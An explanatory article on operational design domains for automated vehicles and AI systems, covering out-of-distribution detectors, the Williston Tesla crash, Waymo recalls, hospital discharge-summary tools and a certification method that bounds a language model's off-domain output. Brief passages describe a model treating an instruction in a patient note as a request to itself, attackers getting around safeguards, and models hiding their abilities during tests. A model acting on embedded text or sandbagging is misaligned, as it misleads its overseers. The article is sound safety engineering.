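A monitor can check whether a listed attribute is outside its limits. It can also check whether an input, such as a camera image, is *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the data the developer used to train and test the model. Either check can raise an alarm without the other, though people often treat them as one.

The hypothetical business-park shuttle can illustrate all four combinations. Its ODD allows cyclists and gusts up to 15 m/s but excludes snow. Suppose its developer trained the camera's neural network on pictures from the loop, none of which showed snow.

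| | Image resembles the training data | Image is unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **All attributes within limits** | A cyclist on a dry afternoon | A cyclist carrying a large mirror that reflects the road |
| **An attribute outside its limits** | Gusts of 18 m/s under a clear sky | Snow covering the road |

On the dry afternoon, neither the instrument check nor the image check should raise an alarm, and in the snow both should. The gusts do not alter the camera image, so only a wind gauge can detect them. With the mirror, every instrument reads normal, so the shuttle depends on the network correctly processing a kind of image it was not trained on, or on a detector flagging the image as unusual.

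The certification claim covers driving within the written limits of the ODD. If the shuttle hits the cyclist with the mirror, the collision counts against the claim even if the image was out of distribution, because cyclists are permitted road users and all other conditions were within limits. A gust of 18 m/s is outside the limits. If it pushes the shuttle into a kerb, the accident does not count against the claim, even if the camera was working perfectly, though the developer has to explain why the shuttle was still moving.

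A developer needs both checks. The first covers only listed attributes that an instrument measures. The second might catch things nobody listed, such as a tree across the road, but the operator cannot learn from it that the wind is too strong.

### How a detector scores an input

An out-of-distribution detector scores each input for familiarity and raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold. The simplest kind uses the network's confidence as the score. If a network sorts objects into pedestrians, cyclists and cars, and its highest probability for an object is only 40%, the object may be unfamiliar. This method can miss unfamiliar objects, because the network has to divide 100% among the classes it knows and can give 99% to "car" when the object is a camel.

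A second kind of detector measures how far an input is from the training data. The network turns each image into a list of numbers before classifying it, and the detector compares that list with the lists for the training images. A third kind estimates how densely the training data cover the region around the input. Christensen and colleagues do this with bell-shaped functions placed on recorded flight conditions, an approach related to older statistical methods that draw a boundary around a set of examples.

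The developer can set the threshold using in-domain data that the detector has not used. If there are 999 such images and the threshold is the tenth-lowest of their scores, a new image has a 10 in 1,000 chance of scoring lower, so the false-alarm rate is 1%. This holds for any score, as long as the new image and the 999 are independent samples from the same conditions.

The calculation gives no upper bound on the miss rate, because it uses no images from outside the domain. Miss rates depend heavily on whether the developer has examples of what to exclude. For instance, the method of Christensen and colleagues wrongly accepted far fewer points once they supplied such examples.

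Some misses are unavoidable, however good the detector is. Suppose that 30% of the images taken outside the domain look just like ordinary ones, as they would when only the wind has changed. A detector that raises an alarm on 1% of ordinary images will also raise one on 1% of these, so it must miss at least 0.3 × 0.99, or nearly 30%, of all images from outside the domain. More training cannot reduce this figure because the information is not in the image, so the developer would need another sensor.

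Nobody can guarantee a low miss rate for every possible exit. A useful detector has to accept nearly all ordinary images, and it also accepts many others that nobody has yet taken. If an exit produces one of those, the detector will miss the exit. A developer can only estimate the miss rate for particular kinds of exit. By the 3/n rule, 60 independent snowfalls without a miss would support a claim that the detector misses at most 5% of similar snowfalls, but would provide no evidence about how often it misses smoke.

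Another reason Christensen and colleagues left neural networks out of their method is that a learned detector needs its own training and safety argument, which would require another ODD. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider this problem for any device that guards an AI component while it runs. They would prefer guards that engineers can build and verify conventionally, but a guard for a self-driving car has to perceive other vehicles, which usually requires machine learning. They propose layering simpler or different systems behind the first guard until the last one no longer depends on a trained model.

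Simple monitors suit some attributes of the operational design domain better than others. A wind gauge or a map check needs no trained model, and a developer can verify it by ordinary methods. Recognising that a police officer is waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road does need a trained model, and it is hard to see what simpler device could back up that model.

### Why most alarms are false

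Even a detector with low error rates raises mostly false alarms if exits are rare. Suppose that one check in 10,000 takes place outside the domain, and that the detector catches 95% of exits and gives a false alarm on 1% of the other checks. Over 10,000 checks, it raises on average 0.95 real alarms and 9,999 × 0.01, or about 100, false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

*0.95 / (0.95 + 99.99) ≈ 0.94%.*

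Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. A system that checks ten times a second makes 10,000 checks in about 17 minutes and would give about 100 false alarms in that time, or one every ten seconds on average. A driver would soon ignore the alarms, and a driverless car that stopped for each one would make little progress.

To make half the alarms real without losing any detections, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500. Lowering the familiarity threshold provides part of that reduction but makes the detector miss more exits.

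Requiring a second detector with the same error rates to confirm each alarm helps a great deal if the two err independently. Both give a false alarm on only 1 check in 10,000, and both detect the same exit about 90% of the time, so about 47% of the joint alarms are real. However, the pair misses nearly 10% of exits, compared with 5% for one detector. The gain would be smaller for two detectors that use the same camera image, because they tend to make the same mistakes, so a camera and a rain gauge are a better pair.

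The share of real alarms also depends on the vehicle's location and conditions. If the chance of an exit rises to one check in 100 during a storm warning, about half the alarms from the original single detector are real, with no change to the detector. An operator can therefore make the detector more sensitive when a forecast or a map suggests that an exit is more likely.

The vehicle can also respond without stopping. Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h while it checks again causes little disruption if the alarm is false. A developer can reserve the full fallback for alarms that persist or that another sensor confirms. This reduces needless stops but delays the fallback, so the safety argument has to allow for the distance the vehicle travels during the delay.

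### A road type the car could recognise

In the best-known crash outside a system's intended conditions, the car was able to check the attribute that mattered. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit the side of a lorry that was turning left across a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. He was using Autopilot, a set of Tesla features that steer and control speed. Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so he was supposed to watch the road throughout.

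The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) found that Autopilot did not identify a lorry crossing the car's path and was not designed to. The car was travelling at 74 mph and did not brake. The driver used the automation for 37 minutes of the trip, and the system detected his hands on the steering wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

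Tesla had advised drivers to use Autopilot only on limited-access roads, which traffic enters and leaves by ramps and does not cross. The highway near Williston was not a limited-access road. According to the NTSB, Autopilot determined the type of road from satellite positioning, commercial road data and camera readings of speed signs. But it still operated on other types of road.

The car was therefore outside its ODD from the moment the driver turned the system on. The crash does not refute a claim about Autopilot on limited-access roads, but such a claim gave no assurance of safety on the other roads where the driver could use it. The NTSB named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the design let the car driver stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in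 ways the manual warned against.

The NTSB recommended that makers of Level 2 systems add safeguards that limit the systems' use to the conditions they were designed for. It also recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, develop a way to verify those safeguards. Regulation 157 imposes such a safeguard by allowing activation only on certain types of road.

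Tesla's response was weaker. After the crash, it changed the software so that the type of road affected how soon the car warned a driver whose hands were off the wheel, but drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

NHTSA had opened an investigation covering 43,781 Teslas and closed it without finding a defect. Its engineers tested the Model S and a Mercedes on a track, and neither car responded effectively to a vehicle crossing its path, which emergency braking systems of that period were not built to do. The two agencies' conclusions are compatible, because NHTSA considered whether the braking and Autopilot worked as designed, while the NTSB objected to a design that let people use the system in situations it could not handle.

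The NTSB could make recommendations to Tesla and NHTSA but could not order either to act. In February 2020, it repeated its recommendations to Tesla after another fatal crash, this one in Mountain View, California, in which the driver was using his phone (BloombergQuint, *Tesla criticized for not responding to accident investigators*). It also asked NHTSA to evaluate whether the ability to use Autopilot outside its ODD posed an unreasonable risk (quoted in a letter from NHTSA, 2020). In 2021, the NTSB's chair was still pressing Tesla to limit where Autopilot could operate (PBS, *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*). By then, NHTSA had opened a new investigation of Autopilot.

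A map check at activation would have prevented this kind of misuse without requiring a solution to out-of-distribution detection. It would also have limited customers to using the feature on fewer roads.

### Robotaxis in floods and roadworks

A robotaxi has no driver to choose the wrong road or take over, so the vehicle and its operator are responsible for every step. In April 2026, two empty Waymo cars got into floods in San Antonio, Texas. The first needed rescuing from high water on 4 April. The second entered a flooded road on 20 April, and Salado Creek swept it away. Crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), citing the recall documents, reported that the road had a 40 mph speed limit and that the car had slowed before it drove in.

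Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, they may slow but not stop when they detect a flooded lane that they might not be able to cross (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). In the situation the report describes, the car detected the hazard but did not respond to it correctly.

Whether the car had left its ODD depends on how one reads the boundary. The car was on a road and in weather in which Waymo had let it operate, and it made the wrong decision before it reached the water. If the ODD excluded deep standing water, the car left it on entering the flood, but it is better to say that the system failed inside its domain and then drove out of it. Otherwise a developer could exclude from the ODD every hazard that its vehicle fails to avoid, and no crash would count against the certification claim.

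Waymo's first remedy was to shrink the domain. According to a letter from NHTSA, the company tightened the weather limits on its operations and updated the cars' maps, and every affected vehicle had these changes by 20 April, the day of the second incident. A permanent remedy was still under development. Waymo said it was limiting access to areas where flash floods might occur during intense rain, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*.

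This is a sensible interim measure because the operator now has to predict which streets could flood and keep cars away from them, rather than rely on a car travelling at speed to react correctly when it detects water. The new limits are only as good as that prediction, and they would not keep cars off a street flooded by a burst water main on a dry day.

A second recall, in June 2026, covered 3,871 Waymo vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Cars had driven into closed construction zones in San Francisco and Phoenix, as ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reported. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons why a car might enter a construction zone at speed. It might fail to recognise the zone, or it might wrongly prioritise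 avoiding another hazard on the freeway.

A better detector would help with the first problem but not with the second, where the car might detect the roadworks and enter them anyway. Both count as failures inside the domain because the cars were on freeways that Waymo had chosen to serve, and roadworks are normal on freeways. Even if Waymo's ODD excluded the closed lanes, the car had to recognise the closure and stay out while it was still on the open road.

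At Williston a person took the system outside its domain, and these robotaxis drove themselves into the water and the roadworks. Conditions can also change around a vehicle, as when unforecast snow starts mid-trip. An investigator who records only that a vehicle was "outside the ODD" omits how it got there, and the remedy depends on that. The remedy was a lock on activation at Williston, and better driving or tighter limits on service for the robotaxis. For unforecast snow, it is a good fallback.

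### When many cars fall back at once

A fallback can also cause trouble. During widespread power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars halted in traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK. If Waymo's ODD required working traffic lights, the power cuts put the cars outside it, and stopping might have been the planned response. If the ODD included junctions with dead lights, which human drivers also have to cross, the cars failed inside it.

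On either reading, the fallback was inadequate for the city. A single car that stops in its lane may be in a minimal risk condition, but a hundred cars stopped at the same junctions can block buses and fire engines. UL's example of a town with rare snow relies on the argument that an *occasional* car stopped in a lane is an acceptable risk, which fails if one event stops much of the fleet.

An average rate of stops does not show whether cars stop one at a time or together. Suppose a fleet of 800 cars averages 0.4 stops an hour. These might be single breakdowns spread over the year, or they might come from one power cut every 1,000 hours that stops 400 cars at once. A developer who relies on stopping as the fallback therefore has to estimate how many cars could stop at once and show how the operator would clear them from the road.

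## How to write a domain for an application built on a general-purpose model

Someone writing a domain for a shuttle or a runway detector knows what the machine is for. The supplier of a general-purpose model does not know how it will be used, but a hospital or software company that builds an application on the model chooses a particular use for it.

Giving the application a specific job makes a safety argument possible. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that when a system has one function, an assessor can anticipate its hazards from that function and the setting where people will use it. For the bare model, the assessor would have to consider every function and every setting. A specific job can also remove hazards. A medical advice system has no need to ask its model how to make chemical weapons, and its developer should make the system unable to ask.

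### Khlaaf's five categories

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes extending the ODD from driving to AI systems in general. Heidy Khlaaf wrote the paper for the security company Trail of Bits, and it appeared on a public preprint server in June 2026. She argues that general models have so many possible applications that, without defined operating conditions, evaluating their risks has been intractable.

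Khlaaf compares this with type certification in aviation, where an authority certifies a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. No standard procedure exists for certifying a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. She therefore considers it unproductive to insist on first evaluating a general model for all conceivable tasks. She wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use, because the same hazard can have different causes and consequences in different applications. For example, a wrong date might lose a court case in one application and delay a cancer scan in another.

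A supplier may replace the model an application is built on, whereas a certified aircraft design stays the same until its maker applies to change it. A developer who follows Khlaaf should therefore name the model version in the domain.

Her AI ODD has five categories, each with subcategories that an organisation can extend.

| Category | What the assessor considers | Some of Khlaaf's subcategories |
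|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field in which people use the system | Human health; law; finance; education |
| Users and agents | Everyone who uses, builds or supervises the system, or whom it affects | End user; data subject; data labeller; human in the loop |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm can arise | Training data; source code; user interface; maintenance |
| Protected characteristics | Groups that may suffer more of the harm | Age; disability; language; race |
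| Assets | What the organisation could lose or expose | Data; computing power; staff; money |

The assessor then fills in a hazard table with one column for each category, plus columns for the source of the hazard, the event that triggers it and its possible effects. Khlaaf gives three entries. In the first, a skin cancer classifier misses cancers on non-white skin because its training data did not properly represent some groups. In the second, a calculation in a self-driving car produces an invalid value that feeds into the planning software's speed limit and makes the car accelerate uncontrollably. In the third, people who label training data may suffer lasting mental illness from reading hateful material about their own gender identity.

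These entries show the method's strength. A hospital buying a language model would probably on its own consider the risk of wrong diagnoses, but it might overlook the people who labelled the data.

### Categories without limits

Khlaaf asks assessors to go through all the categories and subcategories and consider the hazards that arise when they interact. Her finest subdivisions give 16 roles, 17 vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 assets, which makes 36,176 combinations for a single application. No assessor will examine them all, so the result depends on which ones they choose.

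A bigger problem is that most of the categories have no measurable limits. Rainfall in a shuttle's domain has a unit and a maximum, whereas "human health" includes both a program that drafts letters and one that guides a surgical robot. "Race" and "source code" help an assessor consider who might be harmed and how, but they aren't conditions that can hold at one moment and fail at the next. An organisation could add limits at a lower level, as Khlaaf encourages, but her baseline list doesn't supply them. Her AI ODD is a good checklist for finding hazards, but a developer still has to write the boundary of the certification claim.

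Some categories can at least lead to a test. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running the same case several times with race or gender assigned differently and comparing the decisions. A hospital could change the recorded sex in 500 patient records and count how often the output changes without a medical reason. The count would be useful evidence of how the system performs, but it would not determine which patients belong in the domain.

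Khlaaf also treats estimating the likelihood of harm as out of scope. Her risk index combines severity and frequency, and she has the developer add safeguards and recalculate the index until no undesirable risk remains. But she considers the probability of failure an open problem, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Her template still rates the skin cancer hazard "2B" (critical severity and "probable" frequency), though without a method for estimating frequency, the "B" is only a judgement.

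A hazard's frequency can be estimated for a single application. Suppose a language model drafts letters about patients leaving hospital, and the hazard is that a draft doesn't mention that doctors stopped a blood thinner. If the hospital tests 300 independent cases in which doctors did stop one, and finds no omission, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1 in 100. In another example, Khlaaf uses "occasional" for frequencies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, so this result would still leave the hazard in that band. To lower the limit to 1 in 1,000, the hospital would need 3,000 cases with no omission. If doctors stop a blood thinner in 5% of stays, the hospital would have to search the records of 60,000 stays to find that many cases.

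This is a lot of work, but it is possible because the application has a known population of cases. Nobody could draw a representative sample of everything people might ask a general-purpose model. Khlaaf's case for separate assessments is stronger than she makes it, because a fixed use also gives an assessor a known set of cases to count.

Bloomfield and Rushby think statistically valid testing might be enough for applications that need only modest confidence, provided its assumptions hold. They do not accept the usual benchmarks as a substitute. They suggest estimating a tolerable failure rate from how well people do the same job, although society may forgive an AI system less readily than a person. A hospital could base this estimate on the omission rate in letters its doctors write themselves.

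### Context in the safety case

Once a developer has defined a domain, it needs a place in the safety argument. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG) structure for that argument. The structure combines an ethical argument about who benefits and who bears the risks, an argument about the whole system in its setting, and arguments about the models inside the system, which may be general-purpose or built for one task.

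The domain belongs in the argument about the whole system. The developer has to show that the system is safe inside its defined operating context and remains so when it leaves that context. Habli and colleagues observe that suppliers rarely specify a context for general-purpose models, and they recommend assessing safety risk as soon as someone has determined where and how the model will be used. (They treat some behaviour, such as a model hiding its abilities during tests, as a concern in any context.)

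They also warn against describing a workplace from its written procedures. In an intensive care unit they discuss, nurses were supposed to have a written prescription before giving a drug by infusion. In an emergency, or when the doctor was too busy, a nurse might give the drug first and receive the prescription later. A developer who relied on the procedure would assume that the prescriptions were always up to date.

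Some medical systems allow numerical limits, although "an important omission from a letter" has no unit to measure it in. Habli and colleagues describe a model that recommends doses of a drug for raising blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They counted a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive doses as large. Doctors made large changes in 3% of cases. The original model recommended them in 35%, which fell to 8% after the researchers penalised such changes in training.

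Bloomfield and Rushby instead propose *micro-ODDs* for driving. A micro-ODD is a set of conditions in which one particular safeguard works well, and it need not match the ODD of the whole car. A car could have several simple backup systems, each suited to a particular situation, and a detector that recognises the situation and selects the backup. In traffic, the backup might be a forward radar that triggers emergency braking. On a highway, it might use cameras to look further ahead and then adjust the speed.

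The idea partly carries over to text. An ordinary program can check the list of medicines in a letter about a hospital stay against the pharmacy's records, but it can't check the letter's narrative this way. The developer can therefore make a stronger claim about the list than about the narrative. The program does need to check the list. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a method that used a language model to extract materials, values and units from scientific papers with a precision of about 90%. If a hospital's model extracted drugs, doses and units with the same precision, and its errors were independent, it would get every entry in a ten-entry list right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Newer models may do better, but even at 99% per entry, about one list in ten would contain an error.

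### Language models in aviation guidance

EASA has the most developed guidance on domains for learned components, but it is only beginning to extend that guidance to language models. Its November 2025 notice leaves generative AI to a future extension, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

The June 2026 concept paper's position on language models is less clear. EASA did not mention them when it announced the paper, Proposed Issue 03. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post on the paper's opening chapters, reports that language models are in scope and that EASA would allow ready-made models only under strict limits on how critical their function is. The two accounts are compatible, because the announcement did not claim to list every technique. Still, a blog post is weak support for a design decision, and a proposed issue can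 change after consultation.

In a September 2026 paper for aviation directors, EASA suggested questions for authorities to ask applicants, including what the system should not be used for. It also set out a principle for AI tools used by approved organisations. A tool may not need qualification (a formal demonstration that it is fit for its use) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

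EASA (2025) reported that the Lufthansa Group was investigating a troubleshooting assistant based on a large language model and had presented the work at an event in August 2025. The group was working with EASA under an Innovation Partnership Contract, an arrangement for exploring real applications. The announcement gave no operating conditions or results, so it is evidence of interest in such tools but not of approval.

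EASA's principle would be hard to apply to an assistant like this. Suppose it lists four possible causes of a fault, and a mechanic checks each one in the approved manual. The mechanic might still miss a fifth cause that the assistant left out. To verify that the list is complete, the mechanic would have to search the manual independently, which is the work the assistant was meant to save.

### A domain for discharge summaries

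When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary for the doctors who take over the patient's care. It covers the diagnosis, treatment, medicines and follow-up. Suppose a developer builds a tool that uses a language model to draft these summaries from the hospital's records. The table gives a possible domain for the tool. "Not checkable" means that neither software nor a reviewer can reliably determine whether the condition is met at the time of use.

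| Attribute | Limit | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One named version with fixed instructions | Measurable |
| Users | Doctors on the ward's staff list, logged in under their own names | Measurable |
| Patients | Adults leaving a general medical ward after 1 to 14 days | Measurable |
| Language | Notes and summary in English | Measurable, with occasional errors |
| Record types | Signed notes, laboratory results and medicine charts from this stay; no scanned letters or machine transcripts | Measurable |
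| Record length | Up to 30,000 words | Measurable |
| Tools | Read access to this patient's record; no web search, messaging or prescribing | Measurable |
| Summary length | Up to 600 words | Measurable |
| Signature | A doctor who treated the patient signs before the summary leaves the hospital | Measurable |
| Difficulty | No serious disagreement about the diagnosis | Judged by a person |
| Task | Summarise the record without adding diagnoses or advice | Judged by a person |
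| Quality of review | The signing doctor compares every statement with the record and looks for omissions | Not checkable |
| Completeness of record | The record contains everything important about the stay | Not checkable |
| Purpose | The doctor wants the summary for this patient's care | Not checkable |

Software can check nine of these fourteen attributes, and some of the nine exclude known hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby note that OpenAI's speech-to-text system Whisper can add phrases nobody spoke, which can lead to wrong lists of prescribed drugs in medical records. Excluding machine transcripts keeps the tool from summarising such errors, unless a doctor has copied them into a signed note.

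Leaving this domain can be harmless. If a patient has stayed for 20 days, the software can decline to draft anything, and a doctor writes the summary by hand as before. Few automated vehicles have such a good fallback, but the software can use it only when it can detect the condition that puts a case outside the domain.

Attributes marked "not checkable", such as completeness of the record, need different treatment. Suppose a nurse gave a drug in an emergency and nobody recorded it, so the summary omits it. If the domain requires complete records, the safety claim doesn't cover this error or any other that results from a missing note, and the hospital could discover only afterwards that the tool had been outside its domain. The developer should remove that condition and treat incomplete records as a hazard inside the domain. The hospital could then audit a sample of stays to estimate how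 often something important is missing.

The safety argument should also cover review, because the claim depends on how well review works. Bloomfield and Rushby describe people's tendency to either ignore automation or trust it completely. A signature shows that a doctor approved the draft, but not how carefully the doctor read it. Khlaaf distinguishes several roles for a human in the loop, including correcting errors and being accountable for the result. A signature could serve either role, but only the first reduces the number of errors.

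The hospital can estimate that reduction by running an exercise. Suppose 2% of drafts contain a serious error, and doctors find 80% of the errors the hospital plants in practice drafts. If they do as well on real drafts, 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.4%, of signed summaries still contain a serious error. The hospital should plant omissions as well as false statements, since a doctor who reads only the draft cannot notice a missing drug. Doctors may read more carefully when they know they are in an exercise.

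If writing a summary takes 20 minutes and carefully comparing a draft with the full record takes 15, the tool saves 5 minutes. A hospital that bought the tool to save 15 minutes has a reason to let the review become superficial. The developer should therefore base the safety case on the review time that the ward will allow.

### Intended purpose and terms of use

Under the EU's AI Act, the boundary is a system's *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the instructions, technical documentation and promotional material. The provider is broadly the company or body that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. If a brochure advertises that the discharge tool spots missed diagnoses, the tool's intended purpose could therefore be wider than the domain its developer carefully wrote.

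Providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must assess the risks of both the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. This resembles UL 4600's requirement to justify exclusions. A developer can exclude treatment advice from a discharge tool, but can easily foresee that a busy doctor will ask for it.

Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The article expressly includes general-purpose AI systems. If a hospital buys a general chat assistant and sets it up to recommend drug doses, the software may become a medical device that an outside body has to assess, which would generally make it high-risk. The hospital would then have to produce the risk assessment and technical documentation that a manufacturer normally provides.

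The original supplier must cooperate and share the necessary information, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. In that case, the hospital could take on the provider's duties without the documents it needs to fulfil them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments in force since 27 July had postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

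Suppliers also set a boundary through their terms of use, which typically list forbidden uses. These terms work like a permissive domain description, in which anything not mentioned is inside the domain. They are a poor basis for a safety claim because the supplier has not tested every use it does not forbid. A hospital tool, for example, may comply with the terms and still be far outside the uses for which the supplier has evidence. Application developers should use a restrictive default and treat the supplier's terms as an additional limit.

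Terms of use are promises between people or organisations, and a model can produce text about them that has no connection to the contract. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Grok, a model from xAI, once refused a request about malware, saying it violated OpenAI's policy. They presume Grok picked up the phrase from training data that included text generated by OpenAI's models. A refusal that mentions a policy is therefore not evidence that the developer has implemented that policy.

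### A new task in one sentence

A shuttle leaves its domain when it moves somewhere else or conditions around it change, but the discharge tool can leave its domain just because of what a user asks it to do. Suppose a permitted doctor opens a permitted patient's record and asks for a summary that also suggests a dose of blood thinner suited to the patient's kidney function. All nine measurable attributes, such as the user, the language and the length of the answer, can remain within their limits, but the doctor has asked for treatment advice, which the domain excludes.

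Other requests are harder to classify. A doctor might ask the tool to shorten the summary, explain it in plain language for the patient, or list the likely causes of a low blood count. Shortening is clearly part of the task. The plain-language version is for the patient, who may misunderstand things that another doctor would not. Listing causes is a summary if the notes discuss them and a new diagnosis if they don't, so the same request can be inside the domain for one patient and outside it for another.

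To measure how much this ambiguity matters, a hospital could have two experienced doctors independently classify 500 requests as inside or outside the domain. Suppose they agree that 400 are inside and 50 are outside, and disagree about the other 50. Suppose also that the tool makes a serious error in 4 of the 400 requests they agree are inside and in 8 of the 50 disputed ones. The error rate is 1% (4/400) if the developer excludes the disputed requests and about 2.7% (12/450) if the developer includes them. Whether a claim that the rate is at most 2% is true therefore depends on who settles the disagreements. The developer should settle them before testing and publish the disputed examples with the domain.

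The purpose of a request may not be visible. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a safeguard may have no way to tell whether someone who wants a text rewritten is improving their own English or committing plagiarism. In the hospital, a doctor might ask the tool to remove the paragraph about a fall. The paragraph may describe another patient's fall and be in this record by mistake, or the doctor may want to conceal the fall. The request and the record could be identical in both cases. The developer therefore cannot use the doctor's purpose to exclude such requests from the domain, and has to decide how the tool should handle them.

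The records are also free text. A colleague may have written "please advise on restarting warfarin" in a note, and the model could treat this as a request to itself and add advice to the summary. The developer could replace the text box with a single button for drafting a summary, which would stop doctors from typing new tasks. But doctors could then no longer ask for a shorter version, and the model would still receive the colleague's request.

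## How to keep a general-purpose model within a narrow domain and prove it

Replacing the text box with a button limits what a doctor can ask of the discharge tool, but not what the language model can write. To limit the model's output, a developer can train the model to keep to its task, check each answer before releasing it, or restrict the actions that the surrounding software will carry out. These methods differ in how much the developer can prove about the result.

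### Training a model to stay on topic

A developer can start by fine-tuning the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of texts from the domain. Further training can reward it for refusing other requests. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) notes that training makes unsafe actions rarer but cannot rule them out, because a language model chooses its output by probability. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers have found ways around many existing safeguards soon after release.

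Fine-tuning also leaves much of the original model's behaviour in place. Emde and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on Shakespeare's plays, then gave it the first halves of other texts, such as film reviews and Bible passages. The fine-tuned model still gave the typical second half a probability more than 10²⁴ times the limit they could prove for their own method.

A developer could instead train a small model from scratch on domain text alone. Such a model could hardly explain tax fraud, because its training text would include nothing about tax, but it would probably also be worse at its own job. In a toy task of sorting strings of numbers, a small model trained only on that task produced valid sequences 60% to 67% of the time, while a larger model trained on several tasks did so 91% to 93% of the time. Emde and colleagues therefore have a large model write each answer and a small one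 help decide whether the user sees it.

### What a domain certificate states

The domain certification method starts from the set of all text responses the model could produce. The developer defines a *target set* of wanted responses, such as answers to health questions, and a *forbidden set* of responses that lie outside the target set and pose some risk.

Many responses belong to neither set. Emde and colleagues suggest asking whether an attacker would want a given response and whether it could harm anyone. "The sky is blue", repeated three times, is off-topic for a medical system, but the developer can ignore it because no attacker would want it and it couldn't harm anyone. Advice on tax fraud belongs in the forbidden set. A love poem might too, because many users asking for poems would run up the operator's computing bill.

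An *atomic certificate* covers a single response. Write L(y|x) for the probability that model L gives response y to prompt x. The model has an atomic certificate for y at level ε if

*L(y|x) ≤ ε for every prompt x.*

"Every prompt" includes hostile prompts that nobody has invented yet, so testing cannot cover them all. A *domain certificate* at level ε requires this limit to hold for every response in the forbidden set. For an ordinary language model, Emde and colleagues know only of trivial certificates, such as ε = 1, which every model satisfies.

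### How VALID accepts or rejects an answer

To obtain a useful certificate, they propose an algorithm called VALID, which works as follows:

1. The large model L writes a response y to the prompt x.
2. A small *guide model* G, trained only on in-domain text, calculates how probable it finds y, without seeing the prompt.
3. The software counts the tokens in y (words or pieces of words) and calls the number N. It accepts y if log₂[L(y|x)/G(y)] ≤ kN, where k is a tolerance that the developer chooses.
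4. If the software rejects y, L tries again, up to T attempts in all. After that, the system declines to answer.

With k = 2, for instance, L may assign each token, on average, up to 2² = 4 times the probability that G does. The limit has to grow with N because the ratio between the two models' probabilities compounds with every token, even in ordinary medical answers, so a fixed limit would reject the longer ones.

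Call the whole system M. For every prompt x, the probability that it returns y satisfies

*M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y).*

The proof starts from the rule in step 3. Rearranged, it means that the software accepts y only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). The chance that L writes y and the software accepts it is therefore at most 2^(kN) · G(y) on any one attempt, and at most T times that over T attempts. This limit does not depend on the prompt x, so no prompt can raise it.

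If an attacker's prompt makes L much more likely to write a forbidden answer, it also widens the gap between L and G, so the software rejects the answer. The software accepts the answer only on prompts that leave L unlikely to write it.

### A worked example

Suppose a forbidden response has 20 tokens, and the guide model gives each token a probability of 0.01. With k = 2 and T = 1, the limit is

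*2^(2 × 20) × 1 × 0.01²⁰ = 0.04²⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻²⁸.*

Allowing five attempts raises the limit to 5.5 × 10⁻²⁸, which makes little practical difference. If L gives each token a probability of 0.1 on some prompt, the ratio is 10 per token, so the software rejects the response. If the guide model gives each token of an in-domain response a probability of 0.05, the ratio is 2 per token and the response passes.

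The choice of k matters far more than T. In the medical experiments, k = 5.35 best separated medical answers from others. Each token then contributes a factor of 2^5.35, or about 41, and the limit for the 20-token response rises to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. A five-token response with the same probability per token has a limit of about 1 in 90, which is little protection. If the guide model gave each forbidden token a probability above 1 in 41, the limit would exceed 1 and provide no guarantee.

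### Results on medical questions

For the medical experiments, Emde and colleagues used Llama-3-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters, and a guide model with 184 million. They trained the guide model on PubMedQA, a collection of biomedical questions and answers, and then on some of the large model's own answers. Training took about two hours on eight processors. They used answers to non-medical questions from a general reading-comprehension dataset to represent the forbidden set.

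With a single attempt and a domain certificate of 10⁻⁵, the system wrongly rejected 15% of medical answers. On the PubMedQA benchmark, the score fell as the certificate became stricter:

| Domain certificate | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

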